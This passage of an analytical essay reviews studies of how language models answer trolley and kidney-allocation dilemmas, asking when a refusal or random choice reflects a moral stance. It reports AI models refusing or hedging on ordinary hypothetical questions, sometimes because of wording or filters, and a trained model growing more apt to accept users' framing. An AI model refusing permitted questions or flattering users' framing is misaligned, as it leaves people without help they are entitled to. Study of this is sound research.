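| "Decide randomly" | 79.3% | 63% |
| "Leave it to chance" | 77.8% | 60% |
| "Flip a coin" | 73.5% | 52% |
| "Decline to choose" | 59.1% | 26% |

For the last row, for example, the two models account for four of the nine configurations, so the average for the other five is (9 × 59.1 − 4 × 100) / 5, or about 26%. The paper stresses that declining was still the majority choice and describes the effect of the wording as small. Both points are true of the overall figures, but the majority depends on the two models that never varied. The other three models were less than half as likely to decline as to decide randomly.

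This makes sense if the models treated the third option as a way to allocate the kidney. A random draw gives each patient an equal chance, whereas declining either gives the kidney to nobody or leaves someone else to decide. Counting both as "indecision" would group a decision about how to choose with a refusal to choose.

The models' other answers support the idea that they were applying a rule about fairness. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave an average of 5.6 to the statement that it would be unfair to decide on the basis of Patient B's habit, while people averaged 3.9. The researchers also examined written explanations or reasoning traces from 450 trials. In 279 of them, the model rated Patient B highly responsible but still decided randomly, and 97% of those explanations or traces acknowledged that responsibility and then cited fairness as the reason for setting it aside.

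That 97% is weaker evidence than it looks. A program assigned the labels by searching for keywords, and the researchers acknowledge that some of its fairness categories nearly restate what deciding randomly means. For the two OpenAI configurations, the program searched an explanation the model wrote on request, not its internal reasoning. Still, these responses are far from the blanket apologies of older models, though that doesn't settle whether choosing at random is morally defensible.

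### Why do the two kidney studies disagree?

The researchers argue that their results are consistent because models readily choose between patients based on some differences, such as age, health or number of dependents, but not based on blame for past behaviour. On this account, when patients differ only in blame, models leave the decision to chance. If so, use of the opt-out would show which differences a model bases its choices on, and a model could opt out often in one study and almost never in another.

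But the studies also differ in several other ways.

| | *Who Gets the Kidney?* | *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between the patients | Age, drinking or dependents | Past drinking, drug use or smoking |
| Expected benefit of the transplant | Not stated for each patient | The same for both |
| Opt-out | "Flip a coin", listed second | "Decide randomly", listed last |
| Other questions in the same prompt | None | Four, on fairness, responsibility and fault |
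| Models | 2024 to early 2025 | Mostly 2025 and 2026 |

The researchers' explanation does not easily account for the drinking pairs. In three of the 14 pairs in the earlier study, the patients differed only in how much they drank, yet the models still usually picked one. The explanation could still hold if the models took drinking as a sign of how well the patient would do, since nothing in those prompts ruled this out. The later prompts ruled it out by having a doctor predict the same outcome for both patients. When the earlier models answered without any conversation history, three of them always flipped the coin for some pairs, all of which were drinking pairs.

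Better evidence comes from another part of the later study, in which the patients needed hip replacements. The prompt said that smoking raises the risk of infection and slow healing after the operation, which is a medical reason to prefer the non-smoker. Without reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 had decided randomly in every kidney and lung cancer trial, but it chose the non-smoker in 85% of the hip trials. DeepSeek V4 Pro, also without reasoning, went from 33% to 73%. One would expect these changes if the models accept a patient's prospects, but not blame, as a reason. But most of the other models barely changed, and the difference across all the models was not statistically significant.

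Part of the gap between the two studies comes from the prompt. In the later one, each conversation covered many scenarios, and every prompt also asked whether it would be unfair to decide by the patient's habit, which could easily have suggested an answer. When the researchers asked each question alone in a fresh conversation, random choices fell from 83% to 64%. The extra questions and the conversation history may therefore account for about 19 percentage points of the gap, but 64% is still far above what the earlier study found. The label "flip a coin" makes little difference, since most of the later models' answers stayed the same when the label changed. Neither study reports moving the opt-out to a different place in the list, so position bias could also have contributed.

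Differences between the models are harder to rule out as an explanation. Llama 3.3 70B is the only model that both studies tested. In the earlier study, it never flipped the coin at temperatures 0 or 2, and at temperature 1 it did so mainly when it had no conversation history. In the later one, its use of the third option varied more with the label than any other model's, so it must have chosen that option at least some of the time. Because the model was the same, this difference supports the view that the scenario or the prompt matters. But results from one model aren't enough to tell how much of the overall gap is due to newer models having learned to favour random allocation.

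Reasoning explains little of the models' tendency to decide randomly. Models that could run with or without reasoning decided randomly in 88% of trials with it and 81.5% without it. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini account for most of the increase.

A direct test would give the same models both sets of patients, with the same opt-out and no extra questions. If the researchers are right, each model should choose when the patients differ in age and leave it to chance when they differ only in past behaviour. In trolley problems, few models should flip a coin in the switch case, where they usually accept saving more people as a reason to choose, but many should when a self-driving car must hit either one man or one woman. In that kind of case, one of Samway and colleagues' models had to pick at random and report the result as a choice.

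### When a model calls the police

A model can also avoid the listed options by proposing something else. *D2VBench* (Hao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) collects 10,000 everyday dilemmas in Chinese and asks eight models what they would do and why. In one, a pesticide dealer whose products are poisoning a river faces a government ban, a father who opposes any change, and rivals who threaten a boycott. Each dilemma has four possible courses of action, which the models don't see when they answer. Two judge models, one of them also among the eight tested, then match each free-text response to every option it fits.

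Almost every response fitted at least one option. The share that fitted none ranged from 0.47% for Gemini 3 Pro to 1.54% for Doubao Seed 1.6, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance. Hao and colleagues read 100 of the responses that fitted no option. In 62, the model turned to a formal channel, such as the police or the courts. The other 38 offered sound moral principles but no workable plan.

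Hao and colleagues regard the 62 as avoiding risk and handing responsibility to someone else. That is probably fair in some cases, such as when a model sends a family quarrel to court and ignores what the quarrel is about. But going to the authorities is often sensible, and other parts of the benchmark treat it that way. The instructions for writing the four options mention seeking help from institutions. In a dilemma about a flooded road, a response that included contacting the emergency services matched two options. In another, about a business that threatens an endangered species, the option with the highest weight involves reporting the problem lawfully. A call to the police fits no option only when the list omits it, so some of the 62 may reflect gaps in the lists rather than evasion by the models.

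Whether a third course is evasive depends on what the story allows. The pesticide dealer has three months before the ban takes effect, which is plenty of time to ask officials for help. In the switch case the trolley is moments away, so a model that calls the police has in effect left the lever alone. If the prompt doesn't say how much time there is or whether anyone else can help, the model may reasonably assume that a phone call could work. A researcher who wants to exclude that answer has to rule it out in the prompt, as the standard footbridge case does by stating that only a push will save the five.

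The 38 vague responses are easier to judge. They are hedges because they don't tell the person in the dilemma what to do, even though the models could have proposed any plan.

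## Is a refusal a moral stance?

Someone who won't answer a trolley question may be expressing a moral view, for example that the decision isn't theirs to make. A language model can produce the same words because a filter was triggered, or because it was trained to apologize when a question mentions killing.

### The case for treating refusals as a nuisance

Himmelreich argues that GPT-4o's refusals in the switch case are not evidence of its moral views. Whether the model refuses depends on the wording of the question, and it often discusses the dilemma at length after apologizing. The refusal rate for an identical prompt also changed within nine days, which suggests that something outside the model was responsible. He anticipates the objection that refusing may itself be morally significant, perhaps even sophisticated, and answers it by citing the long discussions and the change over time.

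The change over time is the better of those two replies, because a stance that belongs to a model shouldn't depend on the software OpenAI runs around it. But most of the extra non-answers don't seem to come from a filter. Of the 20-point rise, about 13 points were responses that engaged with the dilemma without choosing, and only 7 were outright refusals. A filter that blocks a response usually leaves a stock message, so it would explain the refusals more easily than the responses that engaged. The later sample had only 100 responses, so this split is rough, and some other change to the service could have affected both kinds.

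Himmelreich reviewed 344 responses that engaged without choosing and found that 291 declined to answer but went on to discuss the ethical complexity. These discussions are weaker evidence for his view than he supposes, because a person who had suspended judgement would do much the same. They do count against the idea that GPT-4o avoids the whole subject. The terse refusals, such as "I'm sorry, I can't answer that", give no reasons and fit his view better.

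His point about wording also applies to the answers GPT-4o did give. It favoured pulling the lever in 99% of responses when he asked whether that was permissible, and in 38% when he asked "Should you pull the lever?" If the refusals aren't evidence of a moral view because they change with the wording, many of the yeses aren't either. Himmelreich partly accepts this. He treats the existence of a stable disposition as a hypothesis, and says his data can't rule out that models construct a new answer for each prompt. If GPT-4o does that, it has no stance on the switch case that its refusals could be hiding.

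A refusal can also reflect the developer's stance. If OpenAI trained GPT-4o not to tell users whom to kill, the company may have made a considered moral decision, even if the model has no view of its own.

### Three positions that can look like a refusal

Anyone who argues that a refusal is a moral stance has to say what the stance is. The table gives three possible stances, each with an invented response and a follow-up question that could help identify it.

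| Position | Response | Follow-up question |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended judgement | "I've weighed both sides and can't tell which is right." | "What would help you decide?" |
| Neither option is required | "You may pull the lever or leave it." | "Is it permissible to leave the lever alone?" |
| Declining to advise | "This decision has to be yours." | "What would you do yourself?" |

The philosopher Jane Friedman argues in *Suspended Judgment* (2013) that suspending judgement is, or at least involves, an attitude of its own, and so is more than lacking an answer. Someone who has never heard of the trolley problem has no opinion about it but hasn't suspended judgement. A filter that blocks a prompt before it reaches the model hasn't suspended judgement either.

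The view that neither option is required is a definite moral judgement, but a yes-or-no answer about what someone should do cannot express it. GPT-4o answered that pulling the lever is permissible 99% of the time, which is compatible with this view. Himmelreich did not ask whether leaving the lever alone is also permissible, which he would have needed to do to find out whether GPT-4o holds the view.

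Someone who declines to advise may have a firm opinion and a good reason to keep it private. Pfeffer and colleagues cite evidence that ChatGPT's advice might change how users think about moral questions without their noticing, and they say it handles about a billion messages a day. A model that gives everyone the same advice could turn a contested view into the usual one, whereas a person who advises a friend influences one decision.

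### What Taurek, Williams and Thomson defend

Three well-known philosophical arguments mostly support something other than refusing to answer, though they seem to support refusing to sacrifice one person for several.

In "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977), John Taurek imagines someone with a limited supply of a life-saving drug. One patient needs all of it, while five others need only a fifth each. Most people would save the five. Taurek denies that the larger number is in itself a reason to do so, and says he would flip a coin to give each person an equal chance. Philosophers disagree about whether he thinks everyone must do the same. Lang and Lawlor (2016), in "Numbers Scepticism, Equal Chances and Pluralism", argue that his position does not require giving people equal chances.

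Flipping a coin to decide which of two groups to save isn't a refusal. *Don't Count on Taurek* sets out three broad positions on such choices, which differ over how much the size of each group matters. All three hold that doing nothing is wrong, because both groups would then come to harm.

Taurek's case also differs from the trolley problem because saving people in his case doesn't require harming anyone. Thomson, in *The Trolley Problem* (1985), suggests that Taurek might want the bystander to flip a coin before turning the trolley, but notes that he was writing about whom to save, not whom to harm. A coin toss at the lever would give all six people a 50% chance of survival. A bystander who refuses to act leaves the five with no chance and the one completely safe, which is as unequal as pulling the lever.

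The models that allocated a kidney at random came closer to what Taurek recommends. But this doesn't show that their choices reflect his doubts about whether numbers should count, because only one patient could get the kidney either way. Someone who would always save five people over one could still toss a coin between two individuals.

In his contribution to *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), Bernard Williams describes Jim, who comes across a captain about to have twenty captives shot. If Jim kills one of them, the captain will free the rest. If he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will kill all twenty. Utilitarianism implies what Williams calls negative responsibility, which makes Jim responsible for the worse outcome if he knowingly fails to prevent it. Williams objects that this ignores Pedro's role, since Jim's refusal gives Pedro the opportunity to shoot but doesn't make him do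 it. He also complains that utilitarianism cuts out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves (the passage also appears in *Against Utilitarianism*, a set of teaching notes).

This makes sense of refusing to kill, but Jim's refusal is a decision, so in a trolley experiment it would count as a "no" rather than a failure to answer. The switch case also has no one in Pedro's role, since a runaway trolley has no intentions. In one of Himmelreich's prompts, the people are tied to the tracks, but whoever tied them has already acted.

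Williams doesn't defend staying out of the matter either. He says it would be hard to accept "none of my business" as an adequate reply from Jim, and he doubts that the distinction between acting and letting things happen can settle such a difficult case. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) explains that he objects to how utilitarians think about the choice. He doesn't claim that utilitarianism must give the wrong answer. His argument also assumes that the person has commitments that the choice might force them to betray, so we would need evidence that a model has such commitments before applying the argument to it.

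Thomson eventually concluded, in "Turning the Trolley" (2008), that pulling the lever is wrong. Shaver reconstructs her reasoning in *Thomson's Trolley Switch* (2011). The argument begins with a case in which you could also turn the trolley onto yourself. Morality doesn't require you to die for the five, but if you aren't willing to, you can't decently make someone else die for them. If you can't turn the trolley onto yourself, pulling the lever is wrong whether or not you would have sacrificed yourself. If you would have been unwilling, you still can't decently sacrifice the other person. If you would have been willing, that person still hasn't consented, and you are permitted to do nothing.

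In the version with three options, Thomson also rejects tossing a coin between yourself and the other person. She considers it unfair to impose a 50% risk of death on someone to do an optional good deed. She and Taurek would therefore disagree about choosing at random even if both refused to count lives.

Shaver replies that an act can be right even when the person is badly placed to do it. If I wouldn't accept a blackened toenail to save five people, I can't decently feel entitled to blacken yours, but I should still do it if that is the only way to save them. He also rejects the argument from consent, because most people know that the person on the side track hasn't consented and still think the deaths of the five are worse.

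Thomson's argument, like Williams's, supports answering "no". Shaver comes closer to describing a genuine refusal to decide. He suggests that someone who accepts that they are badly placed to choose could disqualify themselves and find another person to decide. One could extend this to a language model, which might decline because it shouldn't impose a harm that it could never suffer itself. That would be an intelligible moral position, provided that somebody else is available to decide in time.

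### Who decides after a refusal?

A model in a trolley experiment can be either a decider or an adviser. A decider controls the lever, as in the prompt by Schelb and colleagues that puts the model in charge of the trolley. An adviser tells a user what to do when the user asks a question such as "Should I pull the lever?" If an adviser refuses, the user still has to decide, but if a decider refuses in the switch case, the five die, just as they would if it had chosen not to pull the lever.

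So we can't score refusals the same way in every experiment. Suppose a decider refuses half the time and otherwise always saves the larger group. The table shows its utilitarian rate if we score each refusal by what happens next.

| Case | What follows a refusal | Utilitarian rate |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | The five die | 50% |
| Footbridge | The five die | 50% |
| Moral Machine with a moving car | The car stays on course, which spares the larger group about half the time | 75% |
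| Moral Machine as Jin and colleagues word it | The prompt sets no default | Undefined |

The two 50% figures have different moral implications. In the footbridge case, refusing to answer has the same result as not pushing, which most philosophers favour. In the switch case, it has the same result as not pulling the lever, which only 13% of them favour. A refusal could easily pass for ordinary moral restraint in the footbridge case, but in the switch case it has a result that most people would want to prevent.

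In all of these cases, the outcome of an adviser's refusal depends on what the user then does. If users without advice made the same choices as visitors to Awad and colleagues' website, 81% would pull the lever and 51% would push. Engel and colleagues counted an adviser's refusal as a decision not to act, which would then be wrong for most users in the switch case. It would be right only if users did nothing whenever the model gave no advice.

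A user who asks a chatbot a trolley question is almost never facing an urgent life-or-death decision, so a refusal usually deprives them only of an opinion. A model that controls a real vehicle can't hand an urgent decision to someone else as easily. A developer could therefore reasonably train a model to decline in a chat but choose when it controls a vehicle.

### Questions without a single answer

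A refusal may also be the right response to an incomplete question. Venugopal (2026), in *A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models*, calls a prompt underdetermined if its premises are compatible with more than one answer. His example is a scholarship for which student A has better grades and student B has greater financial need. A would win under a rule based on merit and B under a rule based on need, but the prompt includes neither rule.

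In such a case, Venugopal argues, no response can at once follow strictly from the premises, avoid favouring an answer without justification, and make a definite choice. Neither answer follows from the premises alone, but one of them follows once a rule for choosing is added. A model that names a student has added its own rule. A model that asks for the rule has added nothing, but it doesn't tell the user which student to choose.

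The switch case seems to fit this description. The prompt specifies who is on each track and what the lever does. The rule "minimize deaths" would require pulling the lever and "never kill" would require leaving it alone, but the prompt includes neither rule. A model that declines to choose has therefore made no error, while one that answers "yes" has used a rule the user didn't supply.

The argument is nearly true by definition, though, because Venugopal counts any definite choice between unranked answers as biased. It may also excuse far too many refusals. A pedestrian being in the road doesn't logically entail that a driver should slow down. That conclusion also requires the premise that it is wrong to run people over, which nobody expects a user to state. Venugopal lets a model use background knowledge to name the capital of France. If the model can use background moral knowledge too,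 the pedestrian question has one answer, and the dispute about the switch case becomes one about whether "minimize deaths" is part of that knowledge.

Of the three principles that Engel and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, only the utilitarian one came close to stopping its refusals. The deontological ban on weighing lives did not, even though it also points fairly clearly to not intervening. This suggests that the refusals were not caused simply by the lack of a rule, since supplying one should then have stopped them.

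Venugopal's account works better as a defence of some hedges. Suppose a model answers, "If you only want to minimize deaths, pull the lever; if you think killing is always wrong, don't." A researcher would code this as a non-answer because it commits to no option, but it tells the user more than a single letter would. Venugopal recommends such conditional answers, but warns against saying that both options are equally good, because the premises don't support that either.

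Other researchers regard noticing missing information as a moral skill. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) count it among five parts of moral competence, alongside identifying the relevant features of a case, weighing them, explaining why they matter and reaching a judgement. They asked 590 people to compare pairs of responses to 12 published vignettes. For each vignette, the researchers had picked the best of four to six human responses. GPT-4o's estimated advantage over these human responses in identifying further information that might matter is equivalent to winning about 54% of comparisons.

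GPT-4o can evidently list missing facts when asked, but noticing unprompted that a question can't yet be answered is harder. In a second experiment, Kilov and colleagues hid the morally relevant features of new scenarios among irrelevant details, and several models did significantly worse than people at identifying the relevant features.

### What would count as evidence of a stance?

A paper in *Nature* by Haas and colleagues (2026), described in UAB Reporter (2026), sets a standard for moral competence that we can adapt to refusals. The paper, by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities, defines moral performance as giving morally appropriate responses, and moral competence as giving them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. To find evidence of competence, Haas and colleagues want researchers to use questions the models haven't seen before, repeat them in different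 wordings and formats, and vary both morally relevant and irrelevant details. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but planning a surprise party can excuse it, while the day of the week makes no difference.

New questions are needed because it is hard to tell whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) calls the facsimile problem. The trolley problem is a bad test of this. Any large collection of text will include many statements that it has no right answer, so a model could copy a thoughtful refusal as easily as a verdict.

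Haas and colleagues also raise the problem of pluralism. Moral standards vary between cultures and areas of life, so they suggest that evaluations may need to be specific to each culture. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar object that existing evaluations mostly check whether models match human judgements. Such an evaluation can only mark a refusal as wrong or leave it out. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* proposes looking instead for structural conditions of competence, such as stability when irrelevant details change, without first deciding which answers are right.

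For a refusal, these ideas suggest four tests.

One test of whether a refusal is a moral stance is whether the model still refuses when the question is reworded. The new wording must keep the meaning. "Is it permissible?" and "Should I?" are different questions, so a model that answers only the first hasn't necessarily failed the test. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) applies a similar test to the moral features that a model identifies in a story. It compares paired responses by a fixed rule, so no second model has to judge them. Researchers could compare refusals in the same way.

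If a refusal is a moral stance, it should vary with morally relevant features. A model that declines to choose between one life and five should still pull the lever when the side track holds only a parked bicycle. If it refuses then too, it is probably reacting to the subject or to a word in the prompt.

The reasons given for a refusal should also fit the case. If the reason is missing information, the response should name something that the prompt leaves out and that could change the answer.

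Lastly, a model that has suspended judgement should choose "I can't judge" when that option is listed. If only the format caused the refusal, the model should start choosing between the tracks. A provider's filter would probably keep blocking the response.

Each test can mislead when used alone. A thoroughly trained reflex would produce the same refusal when the dilemma is reworded. A filter that reacts to violence would also react to some morally relevant features, because pushing someone to their death is both more violent and, to many people, morally worse than pulling a lever. Reasons can be invented afterwards, as PaLM 2's apparently were when it sacrificed the larger group and justified the choice as saving more lives. Passing all four tests would be good evidence that a refusal behaves like a stance, but not that the model has commitments of the kind Williams had in mind.

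### Applying the tests

The table applies the tests to GPT-4o's non-answers in the switch case and to the newer models that usually allocated a kidney at random.

| Test | GPT-4o in the switch case | Random choice between kidney patients |
|---|---|---|
| Survives rewording | No. Non-answers fell from 69% to none when the prompt described the scene. | In part. Two of five models never changed, but the others were much less willing to "decline" than to "decide randomly". |
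| Varies with relevant features | Little evidence. Non-answers were rare in the footbridge case. | In some models, which chose the non-smoker when smoking affected the outcome. |
| Comes with fitting reasons | Sometimes | Usually an appeal to fairness, but a keyword search produced this result. |
| Persists with an opt-out | Untested | They chose the opt-out when it was listed, so the open question is what they do without it. |

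GPT-4o's failure on the first test is serious, because both prompts asked "Should I pull the lever?" about the same dilemma. GPT-4o could supply any facts the shorter prompt left out. In one response that Himmelreich prints, it correctly states that pulling the lever kills one person and leaving it kills five, but then asks the user to specify the scenario.

The footbridge result offers some support for reading the refusals as a moral stance. Someone who thinks pushing is clearly wrong but diverting the trolley is debatable would answer the first question and hesitate over the second, as GPT-4o did. But if the model had refused because the case was debatable, describing the scene shouldn't have led it to answer yes 100 times out of 100. The nuisance explanation is better for this model and prompt, although Himmelreich hasn't identified exactly what triggered the refusals.

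It is less convincing for o3, one of the two reasoning models in the same experiments. When the prompt described the scene, o3 refused 30% of the time in the footbridge case but only 6% in the switch case. The original and reversed prompts also drew more refusals in the footbridge case, and the difference vanished only when Himmelreich asked about permissibility. So o3's refusals follow a morally relevant difference between the cases, at least when the question is "Should I?" But a filter triggered more easily by pushing than by pulling a lever could produce the same pattern. Researchers could test between these explanations by making the push harmless, for instance by having the user push an empty cart into the trolley's path.

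The choices to allocate the kidney at random more plausibly reflect a moral stance, partly because they aren't refusals. They fit the view that neither patient has a stronger claim. But the same prompt also asked about fairness, which may have suggested the answer. Letting the models answer in free text, without listing options or asking about fairness, would show whether they propose a random draw on their own.

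The most important gap in the evidence on trolley problems is the lack of an opt-out test. Researchers could let a model that often refuses choose between "pull", "leave it", "either is permissible", "I can't judge" and "I shouldn't advise you on this". Its choices would help distinguish between the three positions described earlier, if the researchers also shuffled the options.

### A firm answer need not be a conviction

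Conversely, a model can answer firmly without having a view. *Consistency Is Not Validity*, published by researchers at Google DeepMind in October 2026, shows how training can produce firmness without better judgement. The researchers took 156 dilemmas from nineteenth-century novels and used a logic program to check that nobody could fulfil both conflicting duties. A small Gemma 4 model then wrote eight answers to each dilemma from an assigned ethical framework, such as utilitarianism or Kant's ethics. The same model compared its answers in pairs, and the training rewarded it for those it judged better argued.

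The model learned to write more confidently, using "must" and "should" more often and words such as "because" and "though" less often. On a separate set of everyday advice posts, the share of hedged or indirect replies fell from 25.5% to 6.2%. Its verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas also depended less on the order of the options.

The model's judgement didn't improve along with its consistency. After training, it accepted a user's framing of a problem in 7.5% of replies, up from 5.2%, and sided with the person telling the story about as often as before. Its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable from five options fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. Its consistency also didn't carry over to a related task, in which it compared pairs of arguments written by people. Reversing the order of the arguments changed its preference 38.5% of the time, up from 29.9% before training.

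The new style also had little to do with any particular moral theory. Most of the language changes went in the same direction under all five frameworks, and the model used fewer Kantian terms than before even when arguing as a Kantian. A confident "you must pull the lever" from such a model could reflect what its training rewarded rather than a settled preference for saving more people.

Researchers can get a similar effect without training. When they put four chosen sample answers in the original model's prompt, indirect replies almost disappeared. But the model then accepted the user's framing in 29% of cases. It also hedged more on clear-cut moral questions, declaring 32 of 587 impossible to resolve, up from five.

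These results come from one small model, and the researchers trained each version only once. Their measures of good judgement are also disputable, since a fable may have more than one reasonable moral. The results still show that a falling refusal rate or more consistent verdicts don't mean a model has acquired convictions.

GPT-4o's unanimous "yes" to the described switch case therefore has to pass the same tests as its refusals. When "Yes" and "No" were reversed in the instruction, it again answered yes 100 times out of 100. Himmelreich nevertheless calls such answers defaults and says that defaults, unlike genuine reasoning, don't respond to the features of the case. GPT-4o did respond to one such feature, since it never endorsed pushing when the prompt described the footbridge. But both cases are so famous that it could have learned the usual answer to each separately.
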